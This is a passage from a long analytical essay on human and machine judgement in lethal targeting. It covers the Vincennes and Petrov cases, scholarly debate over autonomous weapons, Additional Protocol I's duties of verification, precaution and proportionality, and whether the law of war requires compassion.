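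A second American warship, the frigate USS Sides, was tracking the same aircraft from about 18 miles to the east. Its crew judged the aircraft non-hostile and turned their attention elsewhere seconds before the launch, according to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*. The Sides was not fighting gunboats, so its crew's judgement gives a rough idea of how people assessed the same aircraft under less pressure.

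### What the inquiry found

The tapes and the testimony differed so much that Fogarty called in a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure of what is happening rejects information that doesn't fit and misperceives other information so that it fits. The coordinator was certain that an F-14 was ignoring repeated warnings, and a fighter in that position ought to be diving. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* reported Fogarty's conclusion that stress, "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role.

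Before the report appeared, Time summed up the leaked findings in the title *blaming men not machines*. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that Aegis had performed as designed and had collected accurate data, but he faulted the way it presented them. When he and the Secretary of Defense saw a mock-up, it seemed to them that a captain needed some way to separate crucial information from the rest. Crowe recommended more work on the displays and suggested that the large screens might show whether an aircraft was "ascending" or "descending". He added that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type, which remained a matter for human judgement.

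The two reviewers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Crowe thought it unlikely to have been decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. He listed other facts that Rogers could not discount: the aircraft had left a military airfield in the middle of a gunfight, was heading straight for the ship and did not answer. He also argued that Rogers would have had to treat an "unidentified assumed hostile" aircraft the same way as an F-14.

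If Crowe was right, much of the fault lay in a rule people had written beforehand, under no pressure. Standing guidance for the region labelled every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", although airliners left Bandar Abbas regularly. Crist ordered the guidance corrected. A computer following the original guidance would have given the Airbus the same label.

Crowe found no culpable conduct on board and held Iran principally responsible. The U.S. Department of Defense withdrew the only censure Crist had proposed. The report rejected Iran's accusation that the United States shot the plane down on purpose, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. In 1992 Crowe, by then retired, confirmed on American television that the Vincennes had been inside Iranian territorial waters at the time. That weakens his case for blaming Iran, but it doesn't change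 what the tapes recorded.

### Stanislav Petrov and the false missile warning

People often compare the Vincennes case with one from five years earlier in which the machine was wrong. In the early hours of 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet air defence forces, was on duty at a bunker south of Moscow that received data from early-warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Relations between the two countries were very bad, and less than four weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people.

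Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that he expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, not five, that he did not fully trust the new satellite system, and that ground radar showed nothing. He also told the Washington Post in 1999 that he had a funny feeling in his gut. Soviet investigators eventually traced the alarm to sunlight reflected from high clouds.

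Petrov could not launch anything himself, and his superiors might have recognised the error without him, so nobody knows whether he prevented a war. Much of the story also comes from interviews he gave years later. But he correctly judged, in a few minutes, that an official warning system was wrong.

A general rule to trust or distrust machines would not help an officer who doesn't yet know whether the machine in front of them is right. Someone might draw either rule from a single case, distrust from Petrov or trust from the Vincennes. The Vincennes crew did not treat their equipment consistently. They believed one stray reply from one device for several minutes and overlooked a correct altitude reading that was on their consoles the whole time.

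Petrov had a firm idea of what a nuclear attack would look like, and he discounted data that didn't fit it, much as the coordinator on the Vincennes did. His expectation happened to be a good one, and a second source of information agreed with it. The coordinator's expectation came from a mistaken label, and a glance at the console would have contradicted it. Making an independent source easy to check would therefore help more than telling people to keep an open mind, which would be poor advice because an officer with no expectations could not have recognised five missiles as odd.

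Neither case can show how often people or machines are right. Both are famous because so much was at stake, while routine decisions get little attention. Warships in the Gulf tracked airliners every day without shooting at them, and most shifts in early-warning bunkers were uneventful. Comparing people with machines would require their error rates over many similar decisions. The Vincennes case also does not show what would have happened if a machine had decided, because Aegis could not tell an Airbus from a fighter.

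### Heller's idealised human

In 2023 the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, argued that errors like those on the Vincennes are normal. His subject is autonomous weapons, but most of his evidence is about people, so it applies to anyone who decides on a strike. The argument goes like this:

1. Critics say that autonomous weapons cannot fight lawfully and humanely, because they lack human understanding and compassion.
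2. This is a reason to prefer soldiers only if soldiers actually use these capacities well in combat.
3. Critics therefore assume, usually without saying so, a soldier who perceives accurately, reasons well, keeps fear and anger out of the decision and then acts on it reliably.
4. Psychological research shows that real soldiers are not like this, especially in danger, and that training does little to change them.
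5. Machines feel no fear or anger, and their sensors and software are improving quickly.
6. It is therefore only a matter of time before they comply with humanitarian law better than soldiers do.

Heller argues that real soldiers, unlike ideal ones, may fail to judge correctly even when they are able to. He adapts an example from Human Rights Watch, which campaigns against autonomous weapons, in which two children run about with toy guns while their frightened mother looks on. The organisation argues that a human soldier would understand the scene and a robot might shoot. Heller accepts that understanding matters here, but he changes the details. In his version, the soldier is a new recruit who hasn't slept for 36 hours and has recently seen a close friend killed. There is fighting all around, and the boys are fifteen. This soldier might read the mother's fear as anger, or fire before thinking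 at all.

He supports this with a long list of studies. In one, 59% of severely sleep-deprived Norwegian cadets were willing to obey an order to shoot at people they could not positively identify as combatants. In another, police officers had to decide whether to shoot suspects who either had a gun or were surrendering. Anxious officers made almost twice as many errors as calm ones, up to nearly 20%. The study closest to the Vincennes case tested naval officers trained in air defence. They watched incoming aircraft in six 18-minute simulations, with information about radar emissions, flight lanes, airline schedules and changes in altitude. They gave too much weight to some evidence because of the order in which it arrived, and remembered more of the information that supported their conclusions than of the information that did not. Experienced officers did no better than trainees.

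These results make it hard to defend the view that a human decision is a safeguard merely because a human makes it. They are less useful for the second half of Heller's argument because most of the studies tested people alone. They show that people make errors, but not that a machine would have made fewer in the same situation. A machine also has no fear, but the people who choose and label its training data and decide what counts as a threat may build their own expectations into it.

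Heller mentions the Vincennes twice and gives two different explanations. He first follows a researcher who attributes the disaster to confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes. Elsewhere he cites scholars who think the crew trusted a machine too little, since they ignored correct information from Aegis. Fogarty's inquiry fits the first explanation better. The air-defence adviser left his console unchecked because he trusted the people who were talking to him, not because he had decided it was unreliable.

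As a remedy, Heller favours moving human judgement to an earlier stage. People under pressure rely on fast, intuitive thinking, while those who program a weapon or approve its use before a battle have time to reason, consult others and look at test results. He calls this "meaningful human certification", a term from the engineer M.L. Cummings, and prefers it to requiring a person to control each attack. Judgement made in advance can also fail, since the guidance that labelled every aircraft from Iran an enemy was written without time pressure.

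### Arkin's robots and the crimes of angry soldiers

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, had already made the emotional part of this argument in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). In a passage that Heller quotes, he wrote that engineers could design robots "without emotions that cloud their judgment". Arkin expected such robots to behave better than soldiers, though not perfectly. He cited the Vincennes as an example of the scenario fulfilment that robots might avoid.

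Arkin's point about fear is partly that a robot, unlike a soldier, does not need to protect itself. Its commander can therefore let it wait until the target's identity is certain, even if the enemy destroys it in the meantime. Rogers fired when he did because he thought his crew might die if he waited, a risk he would not have faced if the ship had been unmanned.

For evidence on the effects of anger, Arkin drew on a US Army mental health team's 2006 survey of 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq. About 10% said they had mistreated civilians, for instance by hitting or kicking them or damaging their property when there was no need. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines agreed that they should treat all non-combatants with dignity and respect. Soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to report mistreatment as those with low levels.

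This supports a link between anger and abuse, but it doesn't show how much of the abuse anger caused. Soldiers who had seen heavy combat or had symptoms of mental illness were also about twice as likely to report mistreatment, and these may often have been the same soldiers who were angry. The survey also asked mainly about conduct at close quarters. Anger that leads a soldier to kick a man during a house search may not have the same effect on a decision to approve a strike on him.

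The case of Alexander Blackman, a sergeant in the British Royal Marines, is closer to a decision to kill. In September 2011 his patrol in Helmand, Afghanistan, found a Taliban fighter badly wounded by helicopter fire. The marines moved him out of view of a surveillance balloon, and Blackman shot him in the chest with a pistol. A comrade's helmet camera recorded Blackman saying that he had just broken the Geneva Convention. A court martial convicted him of murder in 2013. In 2017 an appeal court reduced this to manslaughter, after psychiatrists gave evidence that he had an adjustment disorder, a mental illness brought on by stress, at the time of the killing. The court accepted that this had substantially impaired his ability to form a rational judgement and to control himself.

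Arkin's argument fits this case well. Losing friends or enduring a terrible tour would not have led a machine programmed to spare the wounded to shoot the man. But a machine that only gave advice would not have helped, because Blackman already knew that the shooting was illegal. The only equipment that made a difference was the helmet camera, which supplied the evidence against him. Arkin has also proposed that robots could monitor soldiers and report violations.

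Australia's Brereton Report, published in November 2020, fits the argument less well. The inquiry, led by Paul Brereton, a judge and army reserve general, found credible information that members of Australia's special forces had unlawfully killed 39 people in Afghanistan in 23 incidents. It found that none of the killings was a disputable decision made under pressure in the heat of battle. In some incidents, patrol commanders told junior soldiers to shoot a prisoner to get their first kill, a practice known as "blooding". Soldiers then placed weapons or radios beside bodies to make the dead look like combatants. These were findings of an administrative inquiry, not criminal verdicts.

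Hatred and the strain of repeated tours may have helped to create a culture in which such things could happen. But the people who killed a prisoner and those who planted the radios had time to think, so taking fear and anger out of the moment of decision would not have stopped them. Arkin's robots might have stopped them, because he proposed storing the laws of war in a robot's permanent memory and requiring two people's permission to change them. A patrol commander could not have ordered such a robot to kill a prisoner. But two senior officers who wanted prisoners dead could have changed the rules, and the robots would then have killed without the reluctance that some human soldiers might have felt.

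### Killing without passion

This possibility worries two of Heller's critics, the political theorist Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic, whose work on mercy supplied the argument about sparing enemies. Their paper, *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), was one of two replies to Heller's article published with a rejoinder in the Harvard National Security Journal's *Heller Symposium*. Schwarz and Renic say that few critics of autonomous weapons believe soldiers are good or rational, and that Heller has idealised the machine. For example, he cited a product that detects weapons with nearly 95% certainty, but the figure came from a company's promotional video, and the product was meant for shopping malls and hotels. Vision software has kept improving since, but good performance in a mall would still be weak evidence of how well it would work on a battlefield, where people hide and camouflage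 themselves.

Their deeper objection is that calm can itself be dangerous. They argue that history shows an acute moral danger when people give up their own agency to systematic and anonymous processes of violence. Their earlier article, *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), holds that systematic killing devalues the people it targets and erodes the moral agency of those who carry it out. On this view, removing rage could make it easier for officials to commit atrocities by following a procedure. They apply this argument to systems that still have a person in the loop. Citing press reports on the American Maven system, they describe how an operator could approve as many as 80 targets in an hour, so that approval became mechanical.

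Heller's evidence gives this objection some support. To show that compassion often fails, he cites a list of 20 places where more than 1,000 civilians a year were then dying in deliberate killings. Massacres on that scale usually require planning and obedience as well as hatred, and machines can obey orders. But people obeying orders have done most systematic killing, so this history doesn't show that machines with fixed legal limits would be worse. Whether they would be worse depends on who can change those limits.

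In his rejoinder, *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) mainly asks why it should lead to more violence if the killer has no idea of the value of life, and how having a person present at each decision keeps war from becoming barbaric. He thinks Schwarz and Renic assume that wars fought by people are more humane, and he calls this as much an article of faith as his own optimism. He also makes his claim more modest than the 2023 article sometimes suggests. A state should use an autonomous weapon only where it complies with the law at least as well as soldiers would, and the state must show that it does. He expects machines to pass that test sooner in the air and at sea than in crowded cities, where they may never pass it.

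This is a fair reply to anyone who rejects the comparison in principle. But it leaves the worry about systematic killing largely unanswered, because Heller measures success by legal compliance in each case. An army could comply in every case and still kill far more people if it found far more lawful targets and no longer had anyone reluctant to attack them.

### A better decider or a better adviser

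The other reply comes from the legal scholar Marta Bo, who questions whether people and machines are rivals. She argues that most armed forces combine them, and that the errors arise from the combination. People's assumptions shape the software, and its output then influences what people decide. She would rather ask how armed forces arrange these teams than whether the person or the machine is better. The crew and equipment of the Vincennes were such a team. The error passed from a device set to the wrong range, to a petty officer, to an adviser who trusted his colleagues, and then to a captain whose screen did not show altitude.

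Evidence that a machine would decide better than a frightened or angry person doesn't establish that such a person would decide better with a machine's advice, because decision support leaves the final choice with the tired soldier Heller describes. That soldier is also still in danger, so Arkin's point about a robot's freedom to wait doesn't apply to decision support.

Heller's 2023 article is pessimistic about such teams. He argues that people who supervise a machine suffer from all the ordinary biases and some additional ones, such as trusting the machine too much or too little, and that they struggle to stay alert. The rejoinder is more open. Heller writes that software enables soldiers' judgement rather than hampering it where it helps them identify targets more accurately, and that only evidence can show how often this happens. He concludes that people should be in the loop if the machine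 is untrustworthy, but not if it can be trusted.

This objection is too simple, because a machine can be reliable in general and wrong in a particular case. A human check is useful if the human and the machine tend to make different mistakes and there is some way to tell which is right. Petrov, for example, knew things about nuclear strategy that nobody had built into the satellite system.

A system that feels no fear, such as Aegis, can still frighten the people it advises. A label such as "assumed hostile" is alarming to read and may affect how people interpret everything else. A system is more likely to calm people if it also shows them evidence that the threat is not real. Even people who are physically safe can misjudge a threat because of what they expect. In August 2021 American drone operators struck a car in Kabul and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. According to the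 general who investigated, the operators had expected a suicide attack from a car of that make and model, and overlooked signs that this was a different car. Many of the staff officers who use decision support are just as far from danger, so they have less fear for a machine to correct, but their expectations can also mislead them.

Crowe's suggestion for the large screens was a very modest form of machine advice. If the word "ascending" had appeared beside the track, where Rogers and all his senior officers could see it, it would have contradicted the shouted reports when they mattered. That might have saved 290 lives if Crist was right that those reports were pivotal. But if Crowe was right, Rogers would probably have fired anyway, because he had been told to assume that an unidentified aircraft from Iran was hostile, and nothing on the screen would have shown that this one was an airliner.

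## What Additional Protocol I requires of the person who decides

American guidance in the Gulf treated every aircraft coming from Iran as an "unknown assumed enemy", but *Additional Protocol I of 1977* sets the opposite default for people and buildings on land. The treaty supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and contains the most detailed rules on attacks in wars between states. A planner faces its duties in a rough order, from the first doubt about who is in a building to the last moment when someone can call off the strike.

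### From the first doubt to the last chance to stop

Under Article 50(1), an attacker who doubts whether someone is a civilian must treat that person as one. Article 52(3) sets the same rule for objects, but only for those that normally serve civilian purposes, such as a house, a school or a place of worship. Neither article defines how much doubt is enough. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that the rule on people applies only if substantial doubt remains after checking. In the Airwars story, Christo's score of seven out of ten expresses doubt as well as suspicion, and an analyst who reads it only as a pass mark reverses the presumption of civilian status.

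Article 57, which sets out the precautions, opens with a duty to take constant care to spare civilians in all military operations. This duty applies before anyone has picked a target. In its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the ICRC concludes that armed forces should think about protecting civilians while developing decision-support software, for instance by building tools that track where civilians are.

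Anyone who plans or decides on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. States generally take "feasible" to mean what is practically possible at the time, given humanitarian and military considerations. What is feasible therefore depends on the equipment available. If a tool can find recent pictures of a street in two minutes, an officer with two minutes to spare can't plausibly say that checking was impossible.

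Planners must also choose weapons and tactics that minimize civilian harm. Where several targets offer a similar military advantage, Article 57(3) requires them to attack the one that endangers civilians least. This duty had little effect when analysts struggled to find even one target, but an officer with a ranked list of fifty usually has alternatives.

Even when the attacker takes all these precautions, Article 51(5)(b) forbids the attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries, damage to civilian objects, or any combination of these would be excessive. The test depends on the harm expected before the attack, so an attack can be lawful even if it kills more people than anyone could have foreseen, and unlawful even if, by luck, it kills nobody.

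Finally, under Article 57(2)(b), an attack must be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the harm would be excessive. The duties to verify the target and choose the right weapon fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The article does not specify who must cancel an attack, which suggests that this duty binds a pilot as well as a general. Britain declared that it binds only those with the authority and practical possibility to cancel or suspend the attack. A pilot who receives only coordinates has no way to discover that a house is full of children, so whoever designs a targeting system partly determines whom the duty binds under Britain's reading.

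### States outside the Protocol

By June 2025, 175 states had ratified the Protocol, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States and Iran signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel has not signed it. The legality of American strikes in Iran, such as the one on a school in Minab, therefore depends on customary law.

Customary law consists of rules that states generally follow because they consider them binding, and it applies even to states that have not signed a treaty. The ICRC holds that the Protocol's rules on the conduct of hostilities also exist in customary law, and that the customary rules cover wars against armed groups as well. Its 2005 study of customary law lists proportionality as Rule 14. Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation that publishes guides to the law of war, identifies Rule 15 as the customary form of the duty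 to take precautions. *Principle of precautions*, published by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, matches Articles 57 and 58 with customary rules, including those on verification and cancellation.

The study is the ICRC's interpretation of what states do, and the United States has criticised its method. However, the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* accepts proportionality and feasible precautions as duties of American forces. The presumption of civilian status has less support in customary law. The ICRC's study does not list it as a separate rule, and until July 2023 the Pentagon's manual stated that it was not customary. Under the revision made that month, commanders must presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

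Israel's Supreme Court treated the core rules as customary international law in its 2006 judgment on targeted killings. It required the army to have thoroughly verified information about the identity and activity of anyone it wants to attack for taking part in hostilities, and to verify carefully when in doubt. An American or Israeli officer therefore has to verify, weigh and cancel much as a British one does, though the states may differ over how much doubt rules out an attack.

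### The reasonable commander

The articles do not specify how careful an attacker has to be or how much harm is excessive. The usual test comes from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia's 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose troops besieged Sarajevo. The judges asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances, making reasonable use of the information available, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Similarly, they held that nobody may attack a person whose status is in doubt unless it is reasonable to believe, on the information available, that the person is a combatant.

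A court starts with what the attacker knew or could have known, then asks what a reasonable person would have concluded from it. Acting sincerely does not excuse an officer who ignored an obvious warning. One incident in the Galić case was the shelling of a football tournament in a Sarajevo suburb, where about 200 people, many of them children, were watching. The judges held that the attack would have been unlawful even if the gunners had been aiming at the soldiers in the crowd.

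In 2000, a committee reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the tribunal's prosecutor and considered whose values should be used to weigh military advantage against civilian injury. It thought that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander were unlikely to give the two the same weight, and it expected commanders from different backgrounds to disagree in close cases. It settled on the values of the "reasonable military commander". The committee's report was advice to a prosecutor rather than a court judgment, but military lawyers now use the phrase for the whole proportionality test.

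The committee also examined an attack that someone might have stopped. In April 1999 an American aircraft launched a guided bomb at a railway bridge at Grdelica in Serbia, and a passenger train moved onto the bridge while the bomb was in flight. The crew then aimed a second bomb at the other end of the bridge and hit the train again. At least ten people died. The committee found too little basis for investigating the first bomb, because the crew had only a very short time to recognise the train and failed to do so. Its members disagreed over whether the second was reckless, but the committee recommended no investigation of it either.

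Reasonable commanders have always relied on other people's reports, and the test allows this if the reliance is reasonable. On the Vincennes, Rogers had some reason to trust his adviser on air threats, but the adviser had less reason to trust shouted reports that his own console contradicted. The same test applies to an officer who relies on software, and a court would ask what the officer knew about the software's errors and what other information was available.

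### A strike with numbers

Suppose an officer has to decide whether to bomb a two-storey house. A man has just gone in, and the software has identified him, with 90% confidence, as the commander of an enemy rocket unit. Its estimate is that the strike would kill four civilians, with a range of 0 to 15.

These figures give the officer a reason to look at the man as a possible target. The officer also can't later claim to have expected no civilian deaths, because a court would consider the estimate.

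But they don't establish that the man is the commander. Even if the 90% is accurate, about ten in every 100 such identifications are wrong, and the figure may not be accurate in this town. Suppose the developers tested the software on a group of men of whom half were genuine targets, so the odds that any one of them was a target started at 1 to 1. Evidence that raises those odds to 9 to 1, or 90%, multiplies them by nine. Suppose that only one in twenty of the men the software examines in this town is a target. The odds then start at 1 to 19, and the same evidence raises them to 9 to 19, or about 32%. The man is probably a civilian, although the screen still shows 90%.

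The officer therefore has to find out what the figure is based on and whether an independent source supports it. If a drone could get a clear view of the man's face within ten minutes, and he is likely to stay for an hour, using the drone is feasible and the duty to verify requires it.

The estimate of four deaths raises a similar problem. Four people may live in the house and be home every evening. Or the house may be empty on eleven evenings out of fifteen and hold fifteen people on the other four, all of whom would die in a strike. The average is four in both cases, but in the second case no strike would kill four people. To know how many people a strike would kill that evening, the officer has to find out who is inside.

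The figure also leaves out injuries and damage, which the Protocol requires the officer to count. If the town's only water pump stands next to the house, the assessment should include its loss. The estimate also depends on the identification being right. If it is wrong, the man is a civilian too, and the officer should expect five civilian deaths and no military advantage.

The person who decides next chooses a weapon. Suppose a smaller bomb would lower the expected deaths from four to one, but also lower the chance of killing the commander from 95% to 70%. Whether the smaller bomb is a feasible precaution depends partly on whether there will be another chance to attack him and on what he could do in the meantime.

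Whether the remaining harm is excessive becomes a question only after that, and the software has supplied only one side of the comparison. Killing the commander achieves little if a deputy will take over the rocket unit by morning, but a great deal if he alone can direct an attack on a city tomorrow. A programmer could turn this into arithmetic by giving the commander 10 points and each civilian 2. Leaving aside the chance of a miss, the expected gain at 90% confidence is 9 points and the expected loss from four deaths is 8, so the strike goes ahead. If each civilian is given 2.5 points, the loss is 10 and the strike does not go ahead. Battlefield data can't show which value is correct. In any case, the Protocol's test is whether the harm is excessive, not which total is larger.

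Suppose the officer approves the strike. Five minutes before the bomb's release, a new image shows a minibus outside and people carrying chairs into the house. The software raises its estimate to eleven deaths. The officer approved an attack that would probably kill four people, so he or she must weigh the attack again and stop it if the harm now looks excessive. Waiting until the guests leave might bring the estimate back down, but it risks losing the commander.

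If the image instead showed that the man in the house was twenty years too young to be the commander, there would be nothing to weigh, and the strike would have to stop even if nobody else was inside. In either case, someone has to notice what the image shows. If the staff had set the software to raise an alarm at twelve expected deaths, it would not raise one at eleven.

### Human judgement or a lawful result

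The Protocol requires certain steps as well as lawful results, meaning the right targets and no excessive harm. An officer who picked targets by tossing a coin might hit only soldiers for a week, but would still have broken the duty to verify each target. The dispute is over whether a person has to take those steps.

The ICRC holds that people must determine whether the attacks they plan, decide on or carry out are lawful. It places the duty to comply with the law on the users of a system, not on the system itself. It thinks that careful use of AI may improve compliance, but it objects to launching an attack solely on the basis of the software's output, without considering the other information reasonably available.

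The Protocol's wording gives this view some support. "Those who plan or decide" are presumably people, and so are those who expect harm and anticipate an advantage. But the drafters in 1977 had little reason to consider that anything other than a person might do these things, so their wording is weak evidence that they meant to rule it out.

Other lawyers read the same rules as functional requirements. On this reading, the law specifies what an attacker must establish, and a machine satisfies the law if it establishes this as well as a person could. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, cite the legal scholar Eric Talbot Jensen for this position. They want the law to require human control over autonomous weapons, but they find no explicit rule requiring it in the existing law of war. They would prefer states to write a new rule, partly because stretching general principles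 encourages military lawyers to stretch the principle of military necessity too.

For decision support, both readings still require a person to decide to attack and answer for it, but they differ over how much of the software's output that person may take on trust. Under the test from the Galić case, the answer seems to depend on the task. An officer may reasonably accept a blast calculation from a program with a long record of accuracy. It is harder to defend accepting a 90% identification without knowing how the developers arrived at that figure. Existing law therefore seems to require at least that a person judge the output good enough to act on in the particular case, but it does not clearly require that person to repeat the software's work.

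The legal scholar Taylor Kate Woodcock thinks proportionality leaves less room for delegation than this. Woodcock's *Human/Machine(-Learning) Interactions, Human Agency and the International Humanitarian Law Proportionality Standard* (2024) describes the assessment as a practice of legal reasoning in which commanders and their staff exercise human agency. Software that recommends whether an attack is proportionate reaches its output in a substantively different way, so Woodcock considers it unfit for the purpose. Software that only supplies intelligence can also shape the reasoning, because it may be unreliable or biased and its workings are often opaque.

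The claim about recommendations does not depend on error rates, so making the software more accurate would not answer it. Nobody has a list of correct answers, which weakens one possible defence of the functional reading, that two methods are equally lawful if they always give the same answer. To train a program to recognise excessive harm, someone would have to label thousands of past strikes as excessive or not. The NATO committee expected even commanders to disagree about the close cases, so the program would learn the values of whoever did the labelling.

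This supports Woodcock's conclusion for close cases, whatever one thinks about agency, but it is less persuasive for clear ones. Hardly anyone would dispute the label for the football tournament, and a program that warned gunners about such a crowd could be useful even if it did not reason like a lawyer.

### Civilian deaths as a number

Armed forces used numbers to describe war long before they had machine learning. Dorsey traces quantification in targeting from the Vietnam War to AI. In Vietnam, American commanders measured progress by counting enemy dead. Modern planners also estimate how many civilians an attack will kill.

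*Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) uses as a main example the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, the number of expected civilian deaths below which an officer may approve a strike without higher approval. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting at the Pentagon during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, says the President or the Secretary of Defense had to approve any strike that planners expected to kill 30 or more civilians.

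Such a number determines who approves a strike, not whether the strike is lawful. One expected civilian death may be excessive if the target is a lone sentry, while 30 may not be if the target is important enough. Dorsey worries that people come to treat the number as an answer to the legal question. If the officer in the example has a cut-off of five, the four deaths expected in the house may seem already permitted, although the Protocol does not permit any set number of civilian deaths.

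Dorsey expects software to strengthen this habit. People tend to stay close to the first figure they see, which psychologists call anchoring, so an officer who first sees an estimate of four deaths may adjust too little when evidence points to eleven. Commanders who follow recommendations for long enough may also lose the skill to make the assessment themselves. Drawing on conversations with senior military legal advisers, Dorsey adds that the assessment is meant to be difficult, given what is at stake.

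The order of the steps matters too. Dorsey stresses that attackers must exhaust the duties of constant care and precaution before and during the proportionality assessment. In the example, the four deaths depended on the evening and the bomb chosen for the attack on the rocket commander, and the officer could change both. A figure that appears on the screen at the start can make the harm seem settled before anyone has tried to reduce it.

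A range from 0 to 15 expresses uncertainty more precisely than a note that some civilians may be present, so Dorsey goes too far in writing that deterministic data processing leaves no room for uncertainty. Investigators can also compare a recorded number with the actual toll. The warnings about anchoring and lost skills are more plausible, but they draw on general research about bias. Only experiments on decisions about force can show how strongly these effects influence such decisions.

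### Whether the law requires anyone to feel

Under the articles on attack, a commander must judge what is in doubt, which precautions are feasible, what harm is expected and whether that harm would be excessive. The articles never mention compassion, and a reasonable commander could make all of these judgements without feeling any.

Greipl, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rupture of the Rationalist Assumption of IHL Decisions*, thinks this picture of a rational decider without emotions is mistaken. ("IHL" stands for international humanitarian law.) It also puts critics of autonomous weapons in an awkward position. If the ideal decider has no emotions, a machine looks like a good candidate, and critics have to look for their objections in ethics, outside the law. Greipl's alternative runs roughly as follows:

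1. The law of war requires evaluations, such as proportionality, in which someone has to choose between competing values.
2. People need emotions to make such choices. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio found that people whose brain injuries had reduced their emotions also became worse at reasoning and deciding.
3. Emotion is therefore part of the reasoning that the law requires.
4. So the case for keeping these decisions with people can rest on the law itself.

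Evidence supports the second premise, but that evidence is about emotion in general. Damasio's patients made poor decisions in their own lives after their injuries, which doesn't show that compassion in particular improves decisions about other people's deaths.

The third step is the weakest. The law requires a reasonable assessment. Perhaps everyone who makes one draws on emotion, but the law does not require them to. An officer who felt nothing but still verified the target, reduced the harm and weighed it sensibly would not have broken any article of the Protocol. Greipl does not want to exclude software either, and suggests that it could help people recognise and regulate their emotions in extreme situations.

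More general principles might still protect compassion. In 2009 the ICRC argued from the principles of humanity and military necessity that attackers should use the least harmful means even against lawful targets, and so capture them where they can. That would have made some acts of battlefield mercy a duty, such as capturing Wilfred Owen's running German. Shany and Shereshevsky note that key states and commentators largely rejected this guidance. Even if they had accepted it, the duty would have governed soldiers' actions, not their feelings.

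Shany and Shereshevsky base their own argument on the fact that the law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but never requires them. An officer who lets such a target go breaks no international rule, though, as Renic pointed out, the officer may be breaking national military law. Shany and Shereshevsky regard this freedom to hold back as part of the principle of humanity, and they object to autonomous weapons that would use force to the full extent the law allows. They rest their case on the soldier's ability to do otherwise rather than on compassion, because a soldier may also hold fire on a whim.

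They conclude that this argument does not carry over directly to decision support, because an officer who defers to software chose to defer and could have refused. They treat this formal ability to refuse as enough, and compare the influence of a recommendation with the social pressure that soldiers have always faced while remaining criminally responsible. The position is consistent, but it sets a very low standard, which an operator with five seconds and only a label to go on would meet. Anyone who values the operator's choice because it might save a life has reason to want a higher standard.

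Human rights law comes closer to mentioning emotion. In 2019 the UN Human Rights Committee wrote that autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" raise difficult legal and ethical questions about the right to life. The Committee did not answer those questions, and it did not require officers to feel compassion when software advises them.

The remaining possibility is the Martens clause, which takes its name from a Russian delegate to the Hague Peace Conference of 1899 and now also appears in Article 1(2) of the Protocol. Where treaties don't cover a case, the clause leaves people under the protection of custom, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. Lawyers disagree about whether it can create new obligations or only help to interpret existing ones. Public opinion is relevant if public conscience has any legal weight.

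Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 internet users in nine countries early in 2026. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that machines should never make decisions about life and death without human control. Average agreement was between 6.05 and 6.17 in the United States and six European countries, and 5.71 in Taiwan. Respondents objected much less to decision support. They rated how appropriate each use was on a similar scale, with 4 as the midpoint, and AI that identifies potential targets for air strikes averaged 4.67 in Britain, 4.85 in the United States and 5.38 in Taiwan.

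If these answers express the public conscience, the public insists on human control but accepts software that finds targets. Jungherr and colleagues did not ask whether the person in control should feel anything. The answers depend heavily on the question. An automatic defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention was the least popular use in every country, yet its average score was above 4 in the United States, Taiwan and every European country except Britain. Many of the same people had just agreed that machines should never have such power. A court would find it hard to derive a rule from these answers, especially one about compassion.

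The law relies more openly on feeling where it requires people to disobey orders. According to an ICRC teaching text, a soldier who carries out an order that is illegal under the law of war commits a war crime if they knew, or could reasonably have been expected to know, the circumstances that made it unlawful. The founding treaty of the International Criminal Court allows people accused of war crimes a narrow defence of obedience to orders, but never if the order was manifestly unlawful.

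An Israeli military court gave the best-known description of such an order after border police killed nearly 50 Arab villagers at Kafr Qasim in 1956. The villagers were coming home from work and did not know a curfew had begun. The judges compared the illegality to a black flag flying over the order, and said it would revolt any heart not made of stone. On this account, revulsion helps a soldier recognise a crime, which is close to the role Wilson gives to emotion. But the law does not require revulsion. A soldier who calmly recalled the rules and refused would have met its demands, and feeling revolted would not have excused a soldier who fired.

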